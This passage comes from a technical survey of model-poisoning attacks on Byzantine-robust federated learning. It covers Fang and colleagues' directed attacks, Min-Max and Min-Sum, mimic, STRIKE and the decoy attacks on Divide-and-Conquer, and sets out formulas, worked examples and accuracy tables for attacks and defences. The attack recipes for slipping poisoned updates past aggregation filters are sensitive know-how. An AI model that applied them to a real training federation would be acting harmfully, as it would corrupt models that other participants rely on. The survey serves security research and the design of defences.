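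The malicious clients could have sent −1,000 with the same result. Fang and colleagues show that any $f$ values beyond the honest extreme, on the side opposite to the honest direction, optimally solve their optimization problem for the trimmed mean. They use the same values against the median. The damage to the trimmed mean is bounded because the server still averages the lowest $n-2f$ honest values. If 80 honest values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and 20 malicious values lie below them all, the trimmed mean falls by about $0.42\sigma$ and the median by about $0.32\sigma$.

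Losing a tenth of each step matters little while the honest updates are as large as in the example, but they get smaller as the model improves. The shift recurs in every round, and its size depends on the spread of the honest values, which need not shrink with the updates. The weight therefore stops short of its best value, as it does under the shift attack. In this example, it stops when the honest mean has fallen to about 0.1.

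This assumes that the attacker pushes the same way in every round. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises existing attacks for lacking such consistency over many rounds. Fang and colleagues' attacker recomputes $s$ each round, so its pushes partly cancel when the honest direction of a weight flips from one round to the next. One of their own results under Krum fits the criticism. The simpler goal, which amounted to subtracting $\lambda$ from every weight in every round regardless of the direction of training, produced an error rate of 87%, compared with 80% for the directed version.

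Any extreme value would do, but a server might notice values that are far out of line. Fang and colleagues therefore draw each malicious value at random from the interval between the honest extreme and $b$ times that extreme, or $1/b$ times it where the signs require, with $b = 2$. They apply this factor to the weight itself, not to the update, so if the honest clients' new values for a weight lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the malicious ones can lie anywhere from 0.51 to 1.02. Those values can be up to 25 times the width of the honest range away from it, which a server that looked for outliers would notice.

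With partial knowledge, the attacker estimates the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each weight from its own clients and draws values between three and four standard deviations from the mean. If the honest values follow a bell curve, a value in that range lies beyond all 80 honest values with a probability of 90% to 99.8%. Choosing which direction to push each weight is harder. In the test of the trimmed mean with a neural network on MNIST, the attacker guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the weights with 100 clients and for 72% with 50, so it pushed about a quarter of the weights in the direction that helps the model.

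### Error rates with 20 malicious clients in 100

Fang and colleagues tested both versions with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Every client took one training step in every round. To make the data moderately non-IID, they split the clients into as many groups as there were classes and gave half of each class's examples to one group. They also gave the server the number of malicious clients, which favours the defence. Training lasted 500 rounds for logistic regression and 2,000 for the neural networks, and each figure is an average over 50 runs.

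Besides MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used CH-MNIST, which has 5,000 tissue images in eight classes from patients with colorectal cancer, and a dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. The table gives error rates in per cent as no attack / partial knowledge / full knowledge.

| Task | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 14 / 72 / 80 | 12 / 23 / 52 | 13 / 19 / 29 |
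| MNIST, neural network | 11 / 75 / 77 | 6 / 14 / 23 | 6 / 28 / 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 16 / 90 / 91 | 10 / 26 / 28 | 9 / 21 / 29 |
| CH-MNIST, neural network | 29 / 73 / 81 | 17 / 69 / 69 | 17 / 57 / 63 |
| Breast cancer, neural network | 3 / 17 / 17 | 2 / 14 / 15 | 3 / 17 / 18 |

Krum did worst on all the image tasks because it uses only one client's update at each step, and the attack is designed to make it choose a malicious client. On Fashion-MNIST the model did no better than guessing among ten classes. Knowing the honest clients' updates added only 0 to 8 percentage points to the attack's impact under Krum, so hiding them from the attacker would hardly have protected the server. That knowledge made more difference under the trimmed mean with logistic regression, where it raised the impact from 11 points to 40.

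Neither the trimmed mean nor the median is clearly more robust. The bell-curve calculation predicts more damage under the trimmed mean, which matches the result for logistic regression on MNIST, but the neural network on the same digits did worse under the median.

Fang and colleagues suggest that error rates may depend on the number of input dimensions, since the attacks generally did the most harm on CH-MNIST, which has 4,096 pixels per image, and the least on the tumour data, which has 30 measurements per tumour. The comparison isn't enough to establish this, because CH-MNIST also had a different network and only 4,000 training images, and it was the hardest task even without an attack.

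Other attacks did far less damage in the same tests. Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread as the clients' models usually changed the error rate by 3 percentage points or less. Flipping labels had little effect on most tasks, though it raised the error on CH-MNIST from 17% to 37% under the trimmed mean. A more elaborate data poisoning attack, which computes bad examples by optimisation, took ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 examples for a small version of MNIST. Those examples, spread over the 20 malicious clients, raised the error by at most 2 points under the robust rules, and from 10% to 15% under the plain mean.

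The update built for the trimmed mean raised the plain mean's error on that small version from 10% to 54% with partial knowledge, while the trimmed mean's own error rose from 12% to 27%. This reverses the result for the shift attack, which harmed the plain mean least. The malicious values here lie well outside the honest range, and the plain mean includes them at full size.

The updates built for Krum also worked against Bulyan, which runs Krum first and then trims each weight. They raised Bulyan's error on MNIST from 14% to 36% when the attacker had partial knowledge and to 38% with full knowledge.

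These results are consistent with the proofs for the trimmed mean and the median. Yin and colleagues' limits on the error hold for arbitrary malicious updates, including those built against a known rule. But the limits give only the order of the error and leave out constant factors, and Fang and colleagues point out that such a factor can determine whether a model is usable.

Fang and colleagues judge that their attacks become effective once more than 10 to 15% of clients are malicious. Letting each client take more training steps between messages weakened but did not stop the attack on the median, because it made the honest models more accurate and more alike. Trimming more than $f$ values from each end also helped, but slightly raised the error when nobody attacked.

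Under a steady attack, the training error kept falling until training converged, so an operator would see no sudden rise that might prompt a return to an earlier model. Fang and colleagues gave the server an unrealistic advantage by letting it keep whichever round's model had the lowest test error. Even so, when the attacker had partial knowledge, the MNIST network's error was 69% under Krum, 12% under the trimmed mean and 11% under the median.

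### When the attacker guesses the wrong rule

An attacker that doesn't know the rule can assume one and hope that the updates work against others. Fang and colleagues measured this for logistic regression on MNIST with partial knowledge. (These are separate runs, so some figures differ from those above by a point or two.)

| Updates built for | Error under Krum | Under trimmed mean | Under median |
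|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 14% | 12% | 13% |
| Krum | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| Trimmed mean | 14% | 25% | 20% |

Updates built against Krum reportedly transfer well, with relative increases in error rate of 25% under the trimmed mean and 38% under the median. These are increases of only 3 and 5 percentage points, respectively.

Updates built for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum because they were too far from the honest updates to be selected. A vector that is 3.5 standard deviations out in every weight has a squared distance of about $13\,d\sigma^2$ from an honest update, while two honest updates are about $2\,d\sigma^2$ apart. The malicious updates' closeness to one another doesn't make up for that distance. The same updates worked against the median because, like the trimmed mean, it depends on how many values lie on each side. An attacker who has to guess the rule must choose between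 updates that do severe harm under Krum but barely affect the other two rules, and updates that do moderate harm under those two and none under Krum.

*MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) defends against these attacks by having the server draw an aggregation rule at random from a pool in every round, after the clients have sent their updates. The attacker may know every rule in the pool, but not which one the server will draw. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove that training converges under certain conditions, including on non-IID data, and report accuracy on MNIST within 2% of what they call an omniscient model.

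Their description of a tailored attack is stricter than the directed deviation objective. The attacker looks for updates that make the server's result exactly $-\lambda g$, where $g$ is the result without an attack, with $\lambda$ as large as possible. That may be impossible for a given rule, and they note that it isn't necessarily the best attack even when it is possible.

Fang and colleagues' transfer results suggest that it matters which aggregation rules are in the pool. Alternating between the trimmed mean and the median would gain little, because the same updates work against both. A pool of four rules that included Krum would stop updates built for the trimmed mean in a quarter of the rounds. But if the attacker built its updates for Krum, it would control the entire model update in those rounds, and the other three rules would have to repair the damage.

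### Rejecting updates by their effect on validation data

Fang and colleagues tested two defences of their own, adapted from methods for removing poisoned training examples. Both require the server to have a small validation set. For each client, the server computes the global model with and without that client's update and compares the two models on the validation set. **Error-rate-based rejection** removes the $f$ updates that raise the error most, and **loss-function-based rejection** removes the $f$ that raise the loss most. A combined version removes every update that either test rejects. The server then applies its usual aggregation rule to the remaining updates.

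The tests used logistic regression on MNIST, an attacker with partial knowledge, and 100 validation images. Without an attack, the error rates were 14% for Krum, 12% for the trimmed mean and 13% for the median, and none of the defences changed them.

| Server's rule | Updates built for | No rejection | By error | By loss | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
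| Trimmed mean | trimmed mean | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | trimmed mean | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | Krum | 15% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Median | Krum | 17% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Rejecting updates based on loss completely undid the attack built for the trimmed mean, but rejecting them based on error rate mostly failed, perhaps because error rate is too coarse a measure. With 100 images, it can change only in steps of one percentage point, and under the trimmed mean a single client among 100 rarely moves the model far enough to change even one prediction. Much smaller changes to the model show up in the loss.

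Against the Krum attack, all three versions left the model close to useless. Fang and colleagues don't explain why, but the method of comparison is probably the cause. The malicious clients send nearly identical updates, so when the server leaves one out, Krum selects another. The two models the server compares are then almost the same, and each malicious update appears harmless on its own. The combined version did best under Krum, possibly because it may discard up to 40 updates instead of 20 and so removes more malicious ones by chance.

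In several cases a defence made the model less accurate, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest updates. They warn that the global model would adapt more slowly to new data, because updates based on such data can look harmful on an old validation set. The validation set also has to resemble the clients' data, which federated learning is supposed to leave on their devices. In these experiments the validation set came from the test data, a better match than most operators could expect.

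FLTrust, a later defence that Zhang and colleagues describe, also relies on clean data held by the server but doesn't leave clients out one at a time. The server computes its own update from a small dataset and weights each client's update by its cosine similarity to the server's, or by zero if the similarity is negative. Twenty copies of $-\lambda s$ would then get no weight, as long as the server's update mostly agrees with $s$.

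## Updates that stay within the distances between honest clients

Updates designed to defeat the trimmed mean have no effect on Krum, so an attack can fail completely if the attacker guesses the server's aggregation rule wrong. In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) describe an attack that doesn't require knowing the rule. It keeps the malicious update within the distances that separate the honest ones.

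All the malicious clients send the same vector,

$$g_{\text{mal}} = \bar g + \gamma p,$$

where $\bar g$ is the mean of the honest updates, $p$ is a harmful direction chosen beforehand, and $\gamma$ is the largest multiple that satisfies a distance limit. An attacker who can't see the honest updates again estimates them from its own clients.

### The Min-Max and Min-Sum limits

Under **Min-Max**, the malicious update's distance to the honest update furthest from it must not exceed the largest distance between any two honest updates:

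$$\max_i \lVert g_{\text{mal}} - g_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert$$

Under **Min-Sum**, the attacker adds up the squared distances from the malicious update to all the honest ones. The total must not exceed the largest such total for an honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert g_{\text{mal}} - g_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert^2$$

(Zhang and colleagues print the right side as a sum over all pairs of honest clients, which would allow a much larger $\gamma$. Their description in words matches the original.)

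Suppose three honest clients send (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −1). Their mean is (1, 0), and the harmful direction is (−1, 0), so the malicious update is $(1-\gamma, 0)$. The two outer honest updates are 2 apart, and the malicious update is $\sqrt{\gamma^2+1}$ from each of them. Min-Max therefore allows $\gamma = \sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$, which gives (−0.73, 0), an update that points in the opposite direction to the honest mean. Min-Sum compares sums of squared distances to the honest updates. The malicious update's sum is $3\gamma^2 + 2$ and the largest honest sum is $1 + 4 = 5$, so $\gamma$ can be at most 1, which gives (0, 0), an update that contributes nothing to training.

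Min-Sum is tighter here because of a property of the mean. For any vector $x$ and $h$ honest clients,

$$\sum_j \lVert x - g_j \rVert^2 = h\,\lVert x - \bar g \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert g_j - \bar g \rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same on both sides of the Min-Sum limit and cancels, so the malicious update may lie as far from the honest mean as the furthest honest update does, which is 1 in the example. Min-Max bases its limit on the distance between two honest updates, which can be up to twice as large if they lie on opposite sides of the mean.

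Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as generally stricter than Min-Max, but a single honest outlier can make it looser. If ten honest clients send 0 and an eleventh sends 10, an attacker who wants to send the lowest possible value can go no lower than 0 under Min-Max, but can reach about −8.2 under Min-Sum.

### Choosing the harmful direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr test three directions:

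- The **inverse unit vector**, $-\bar g / \lVert \bar g \rVert$, points directly against the honest mean.
- The **inverse sign**, $-\text{sign}(\bar g)$, moves every weight equally far, as in Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum.
- The **inverse standard deviation**, $-\sigma$, lowers each entry in proportion to how much the honest clients disagree about it.

The most effective perturbation depends on the task. Under Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the inverse standard deviation lowered the model's accuracy by 36.8 percentage points, the inverse sign by 16.3 and the inverse unit vector by 14.2. Under Krum on MNIST, the inverse sign lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, but the inverse unit vector raised it by 4.7. On Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, the inverse unit vector was the most effective under every rule.

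An attacker can find the most damaging direction by simulating a small federation on its own data and trying each direction there. For example, an attacker with 20 malicious clients among 100 simulates 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones. The direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most damage in the real training. If the attacker doesn't know the server's aggregation rule, it picks the direction that works against the most rules.

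With the inverse standard deviation as its direction, the attack differs from *A Little Is Enough* only in the size of the shift. If honest errors are independent across many weights, each honest update lies about $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ from the mean, and two of them lie about $\sqrt2\,\lVert\sigma\rVert$ apart. Both limits then allow $\gamma \approx 1$, a shift of one standard deviation. For 10 malicious clients among 50, the normal-distribution formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift of only 0.25 standard deviations.

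### Searching for the largest multiple

The search works for any yes-or-no condition. The attacker starts with a large $\gamma$ and lowers it in steps until the condition holds, then raises it again, halving the step each time. For Min-Max in the example, a search that starts at 4 rejects 4 and 2, accepts 1 and 1.5, rejects 1.75, and closes in on 1.73. Fang and colleagues' search for Krum stops at the first value that works, which here would be 1. (The published pseudocode halves the step once too often, so it can never get below half its starting value. This is presumably a slip.)

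For an attacker who knows the aggregation rule, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr replace the distance limit with a condition on the rule's behaviour. The attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects the malicious update, or at which Multi-Krum and Bulyan still select all $f$ malicious updates. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker chooses the $\gamma$ that moves the result furthest from $\bar g$.

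### Damage with a fifth of the clients malicious

The experiments used 50 clients for CIFAR-10, 80 for Purchase and 100 for MNIST, all with IID data, and each client sent one gradient per round. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,400 people, and each person's characters were held by a separate client. These data are non-IID because handwriting differs between people, and 60 clients took part in each round. One fifth of the clients were malicious. The reported accuracy is for the best model from any round, averaged over three runs.

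The table gives attack impact in percentage points when the attacker knows neither the rule nor the honest updates. Each cell lists *A Little Is Enough* / Min-Max / Min-Sum.

| Task | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 18 / 14 / 30 | 20 / 32 / 30 | 30 / 41 / 41 | 19 / 39 / 28 | 20 / 34 / 40 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 22 / 10 / 26 | 23 / 32 / 26 | 33 / 43 / 47 | 24 / 34 / 20 | 28 / 34 / 30 |
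| Purchase | −18 / 61 / 61 | 2 / 20 / 16 | 8 / 28 / 30 | 2 / 27 / 15 | −2 / 13 / 13 |
| MNIST | 9 / 1 / 25 | 3 / 15 / 13 | 7 / 5 / 8 | 5 / 9 / 9 | 2 / 3 / 2 |
| FEMNIST | 0 / 1 / 8 | 10 / 80 / 61 | 21 / 19 / 30 | 14 / 25 / 25 | 6 / 20 / 17 |

At least one of the new attacks did more harm than the older one in every cell. The size of the shift probably explains part of the gain, because Baruch and colleagues used a full standard deviation in their own CIFAR-10 test, which is about what the new limits allow.

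The −18 for Purchase under Krum means that the older attack improved the model. This probably happened because Krum selected the malicious update, which was so close to the average of many honest updates that it was a better training step than any single client's update.

Min-Sum generally does more harm than Min-Max under Krum and Bulyan, which reject the more extreme Min-Max updates more often. Min-Max does more harm under Multi-Krum. According to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, Multi-Krum selects fewer Min-Max updates than Min-Sum updates, but each one damages the average more.

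The attacks did less harm on CIFAR-10 when only 10 of the 50 clients took part in each round. The impact of the attack tailored to the trimmed mean fell from 46 points to 14, because in many rounds the server selected few or no malicious clients.

*FedReview* (2024) disputes that the two attacks work in practice and finds them ineffective even against a server with no defence. It points out that the malicious update is usually just a scaled reversal, $-\lambda \bar g$ with

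$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma}{\lVert \bar g \rVert} - 1,$$

and that $\lambda$ is too small to cancel the honest updates. This holds exactly for the inverse unit vector, though not for the other two directions. To turn the plain mean around with a fifth of the clients, $\lambda$ has to exceed 4, so the distance limit has to be more than five times the length of the honest mean. That is plausible for noisy single gradients, which is what Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested. It is much less plausible once clients take many training steps and send long updates that largely agree.

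### What knowing the rule adds

The next table compares Fang and colleagues' attack with the tailored version of the new attack when the attacker knows the aggregation rule but not the honest updates.

| Task | Krum | Multi-Krum | Bulyan | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 20 / 43 | 11 / 35 | 12 / 35 | 13 / 45 | 13 / 39 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 8 / 32 | 9 / 32 | 25 / 44 | 22 / 37 | 25 / 31 |
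| Purchase | 4 / 61 | 12 / 18 | 21 / 28 | 2 / 22 | −1 / 14 |
| MNIST | 17 / 24 | 11 / 16 | 7 / 8 | 2 / 11 | 2 / 4 |
| FEMNIST | 2 / 3 | 31 / 57 | 36 / 41 | 8 / 20 | 1 / 18 |

The tailored attack lowers accuracy the most in every comparison. Fang and colleagues had reported far more damage from their own attack, but on data they had deliberately made non-IID.

The gap under the trimmed mean needs another explanation, because Fang and colleagues' values already move each weight as far as the rule allows in a single round. On CIFAR-10, the reason may be that the new attack is consistent between rounds. It uses the inverse standard deviation, which has the same sign for every weight in every round, so its pushes accumulate. *PoisonedFL* nevertheless lists it among the attacks that neglect such consistency. Consistency can't explain the gap on Purchase, where the attacker used the inverse unit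 vector. With that vector, both attacks should push each weight in the same direction by about the same amount, yet one lowered accuracy by 2 points and the other by 22.

Knowing the aggregation rule gave surprisingly little advantage. In 13 of the 25 cells, the better of Min-Max and Min-Sum lowered accuracy more than the tailored attack did, though an attacker couldn't be sure beforehand which of the two would be better. The largest such difference was on FEMNIST under Multi-Krum, where Min-Max lowered accuracy by 80 points and the tailored attack by 57. The tailored attack is designed to get every malicious update selected by Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates weak, and a few stronger ones evidently did more damage.

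Two other defences did depend on secrecy. Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) drops updates whose cosine similarity to a weighted average is unusual. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the tailored attack lowered AFA's accuracy by 47 points and Min-Max lowered it by 22. The second defence, Fang and colleagues' validation test, scores clients by leaving out one at a time. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr defeat it with enormous updates, which the trimmed mean discards whether or not one client is left out. Every client therefore gets nearly the same score, and some malicious ones survive. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy by 84 points. The result seems to depend on the server taking the plain mean of the surviving updates. In Fang and colleagues' design, the server applies the trimmed mean again, which should remove most of the enormous values.

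Seeing the honest updates helped the attacker most under Krum, where the attacker has to tune one vector precisely. On FEMNIST, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by 30 points with that knowledge and by 3 without it. Attacking Krum also took the fewest malicious clients, and 5% were enough to reduce the CIFAR-10 model to guessing.

### Divide-and-Conquer

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr propose a defence, **Divide-and-Conquer** (DnC), that looks for a direction many updates share instead of measuring each update's distance from the others.

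1. The server picks $b$ of the $d$ weights at random and ignores the rest for now.
2. It subtracts the clients' mean from each shortened update.
3. It finds the direction $v$ along which the results vary most (the top singular vector).
4. It scores each client by $\langle \tilde g_i - \mu, v \rangle^2$, its squared distance from the mean $\mu$ along $v$, and removes the $cf$ clients with the highest scores, where $c$ is usually 1.
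5. It can repeat this with other random weights. It then averages the full updates of the clients that survived every time.

The attack uses sampling because finding $v$ for a model with a million weights would take too much time and memory. The main experiments used 10,000 weights and a single pass.

In the example with three honest clients, suppose a fourth sends the Min-Max update (−0.73, 0), and the server uses both coordinates. The total squared variation is 2.25 along the first axis and 2 along the second, so $v$ is the first axis and the malicious client gets the highest score. If the fourth client sends the Min-Sum update (0, 0) instead, the variation along the first axis is only 0.75, so $v$ is the second axis and DnC removes an honest client that sent (1, 1) or (1, −1).

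IID data and a large model favour the server much more. In an example with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, the server samples 10,000 weights, and the honest errors are independent with size $\sigma$. If the malicious clients send identical updates, shifted by one standard deviation in every weight, the squared variation along their common direction is about $80{,}000\,\sigma^2$. The honest errors scatter over thousands of directions and reach only about $11{,}000\,\sigma^2$ in the direction where they vary most. Sending identical updates therefore exposes the attack here, although it helps an attacker against Krum.

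The proof makes this a condition on distance. Let $\varepsilon$ be the malicious share, and let $\sigma^2$ now limit the variance within each group, honest and malicious, in any direction. If the two groups' means satisfy

$$\lVert \mu_{\text{hon}} - \mu_{\text{mal}} \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

there is a cut-off along $v$ such that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the honest updates lies beyond it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the malicious ones lies within it. For $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the means have to be about $5.5\sigma$ apart. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr call this a guarantee that malicious updates are removed, but it allows almost a fifth of them to survive.

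They also built an attack on DnC that uses the largest $\gamma$ at which DnC removes none of the malicious updates. The attacker knows the algorithm and the honest updates, but not which weights the server will sample. The table gives attack impact in percentage points on IID data. The last column shows the impact of the strongest attack against whichever older rule ended with the highest accuracy.

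| Task | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Built for other rules | Built for DnC | Best older rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 3.5 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 36.8 (Multi-Krum) |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 6.3 | 32.5 (Multi-Krum) |
| Purchase | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.4 (AFA) |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 (AFA) |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is large. On the two easier tasks, AFA was already nearly as good.

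### When DnC's assumptions fail

Zhang and colleagues list DnC among the defences that assume balanced IID data, and its results on FEMNIST support this. When the attacker saw the honest updates, Min-Sum lowered the model's accuracy by 79.3 points from 86.6%. Honest updates from people with different handwriting vary strongly in different directions, as along the second axis in the example, and DnC may remove those clients instead of the malicious ones. When the attacker saw only its own clients' data, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points, to 73.9%, while none of the older rules kept it above about 62%. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also tried resampling, which is meant to make the updates more alike before the server filters them, but the largest loss in that setting then rose to 79.1 points.

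Results from later tests on non-IID data vary in how serious they show the weakness to be. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023), DnC's accuracy on the photograph dataset ImageNet-12 fell to 5.6% under one attack, but was between 55% and 60% under five others. Splitting the updates into pieces before applying DnC raised accuracy to at least 63% under all six. *DP2Guard* (2025) reports that its own defence outperformed DnC by only 1 to 5% on non-IID Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, under attacks that included Min-Max and Min-Sum.

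The other assumption is that the malicious updates form one tight group. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack on DnC satisfies it, since all its malicious clients send the same vector. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) violates it by using a decoy. One malicious client sends an update extremely far from the mean in one direction, and the other malicious clients send updates a fiftieth as far away in a perpendicular direction. The decoy determines $v$, and the other malicious updates have almost no component along $v$, so DnC keeps them.

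Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and honest updates lie at an average distance of 1 from their mean. If the decoy is at distance 100, the other nine malicious updates are at distance 2. DnC removes the decoy and nine honest clients, and the nine remaining malicious updates shift the average of the 40 survivors by 0.45. If the decoy is at distance 10,000, the other nine are at distance 200 and the shift is 45. The decoy's direction stays perpendicular to that of the other nine on any sample of weights, so choosing other weights doesn't help.

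Choudhary and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 weights of a CIFAR-10 network with 20% malicious clients. They measured the shift in a single round, not the loss of accuracy, and had to write their own version of DnC because the published code didn't include it. Clipping norms before the filter would limit how far away the decoy could be, and so limit the damage.

A more thorough remedy is to recompute $v$ after each removal, as a family of stronger rules does. Their worst-case error doesn't grow with the number of weights, but finding $v$ repeatedly in a large model takes so much computation that practical versions divide the weights into chunks and filter each separately. Choudhary and colleagues' main attack, HiDRA, exploits this division. In every chunk, the malicious updates point against the honest mean but stay close enough to it to keep the variation below the filter's threshold.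 The small errors add up to a total that grows with the square root of the number of chunks. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell in several cases from over 80% to below 10%, while earlier attacks on the same rules lowered it by less than 5%. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) addresses the heavy computation with RandEigen, a rule designed to run in time almost proportional to the size of its input.

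## Attacks that exploit differences between clients' data

When clients hold different kinds of data, even their honest updates are far apart. A server that filters updates strictly will therefore discard honest clients whose data are unusual, so the model never learns from them, but a filter loose enough to keep those clients also admits malicious updates that are just as far from the rest.

Larger batches and momentum bring honest clients' updates closer together on IID data, but they don't help when the clients' data differ. If a client has only pictures of sevens, its update reflects only sevens, however many pictures it averages over.

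Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that robust aggregation rules can fail when clients' data differ, even if every client is honest. Suppose that six of eleven clients send −1 and five send 1. The mean is −0.09, but Krum and the median both return −1, which doesn't reflect the five clients that sent 1. In the experiment, 24 honest clients trained on MNIST, with each digit about half as common as the one before. The images were sorted by digit before being divided among the clients, so about half the clients held only the most common digit. The mean reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. The test images had the same imbalance, so a model that recognized only the three most common digits could score about 87%. When the images were distributed at random, every rule reached at least 97.7%.

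### Copying one honest client

In the **mimic attack**, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose in the same paper, all the malicious clients send an exact copy of one honest client's update, so that client's data count several times over. Because the copies are identical to an update that an honest client computed, no test of length or direction can reject them without also rejecting the original.

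Suppose ten honest clients each hold a different digit, and the model has one weight per digit. Each client's update is 1 for its own digit and 0 for the others, so the honest average is 0.1 for every digit. Two malicious clients then send the same update as the client that holds the sevens.

| Rule | Result for sevens | Result for the other nine digits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.083 each |
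| Krum | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping ten | 0.3 | 0.1 for seven digits, 0 for two |
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |

Two different updates have a squared distance of 2, and Krum adds up the distances to eight neighbours. Most clients therefore score 16, but the three identical updates score 12, and Krum returns the sevens in every round. The trimmed mean drops the two highest values for each weight. For threes, that removes the only client that has any, while one of the three sevens survives. The median learns nothing here, and wouldn't without the attack either. Only the mean still learns all ten digits, slightly more slowly for nine of them. (Real updates overlap more than these, so the losses are less clear-cut.)

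To choose a target, the attacker watches the honest updates for about one pass through the data, finds the direction in which they vary most, and picks the client furthest out along it. It must then see that client's update in every round before sending copies of it, which is a strong assumption. A server could stop the attack by counting identical updates only once, without revealing who copied whom. Adding a little noise to each copy would evade this check.

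Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 5 malicious clients among 25. In the non-IID case, each of the 20 honest clients held mostly one digit. The table gives accuracy under attack after 600 rounds. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

| Rule | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |
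| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the attack's impact, because Krum and the median would probably have lost accuracy on these non-IID data anyway. Krum did much better in a later test. In *Fixing by Mixing*, with 4 of 17 clients malicious, it reached 86.8% accuracy on strongly non-IID MNIST under the mimic attack, but only 10.2% under the shift attack of Baruch and colleagues. That test divided the data differently, used momentum, and reported each run's best accuracy instead of its average over the last rounds. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the two tests.

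### Hiding where honest updates crowd together

In *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) exploit a group of honest clients instead of one. They plotted honest updates from training on non-IID data and found a dense cluster some distance from the honest mean, a pattern they call gradient skew. A few clients with unusual data can pull the mean away from this cluster, while robust aggregation rules tend to favor updates in the cluster.

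The evidence for the skew is visual. Liu and colleagues used a nonlinear method to plot each update as a point, and they warn that the mean of the honest updates need not appear at the centre of the points.

Their attack, STRIKE, assumes that the attacker sees all the honest updates. It has three steps.

1. The attacker computes the honest mean $\bar g$ and the coordinate-wise median. By a rule of thumb from the statistician Karl Pearson, the crowd lies on the same side of the mean as the median does.
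2. It measures how far each honest update lies in the direction from the mean to the median, and takes the $n-2f$ furthest as the crowd $S$.
3. Every malicious client sends

$$g_{\text{mal}} = \bar g_S + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\bar g_S - \bar g) \odot \sigma_S,$$

where $\bar g_S$ and $\sigma_S$ are the crowd's mean and standard deviation for each weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attacker makes $\alpha$ as large as it can without putting the malicious update further from any member of the crowd than the two most distant members are from each other. This is the Min-Max limit, applied to the crowd instead of to all honest clients. (One formula in the paper leaves out $\bar g$ inside the sign, which could push a weight the wrong way. The pseudocode builds the update as above.)

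The malicious clients and the honest clients in the crowd together number $n-f$, the number of clients the server expects to be honest. The remaining $f$ honest clients therefore look to the server like the attackers.

Suppose that eight honest clients send 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 2.0 and 2.5 for one weight, and that two other clients are malicious. The honest values have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.35, and the six lowest cluster around a mean of 0.25. If both malicious clients send 0, as one honest client did, Multi-Krum keeps the eight lowest of the ten values and returns 0.19, a quarter of the honest mean. Most of this error comes from excluding the honest clients that sent 2.0 and 2.5, and the malicious values add a little more.

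### Accuracy by dataset and degree of heterogeneity

Liu and colleagues compared STRIKE with six older attacks, including mimic, Min-Max and Min-Sum, on CIFAR-10, ImageNet-12 and FEMNIST. They made 20% of the clients malicious. Each cell gives the model's accuracy under the most damaging older attack, then under STRIKE.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-12 | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 47.6% / 42.9% | 52.7% / 27.2% | 62.1% / 22.1% |
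| Median | 49.2% / 48.3% | 51.4% / 43.0% | 58.4% / 55.2% |
| Geometric median | 53.6% / 52.9% | 59.7% / 43.3% | 66.2% / 39.4% |
| Centred clipping | 51.0% / 50.7% | 11.4% / 8.3% | 72.1% / 18.9% |
| DnC | 60.8% / 59.2% | 59.8% / 53.4% | 75.4% / 17.6% |

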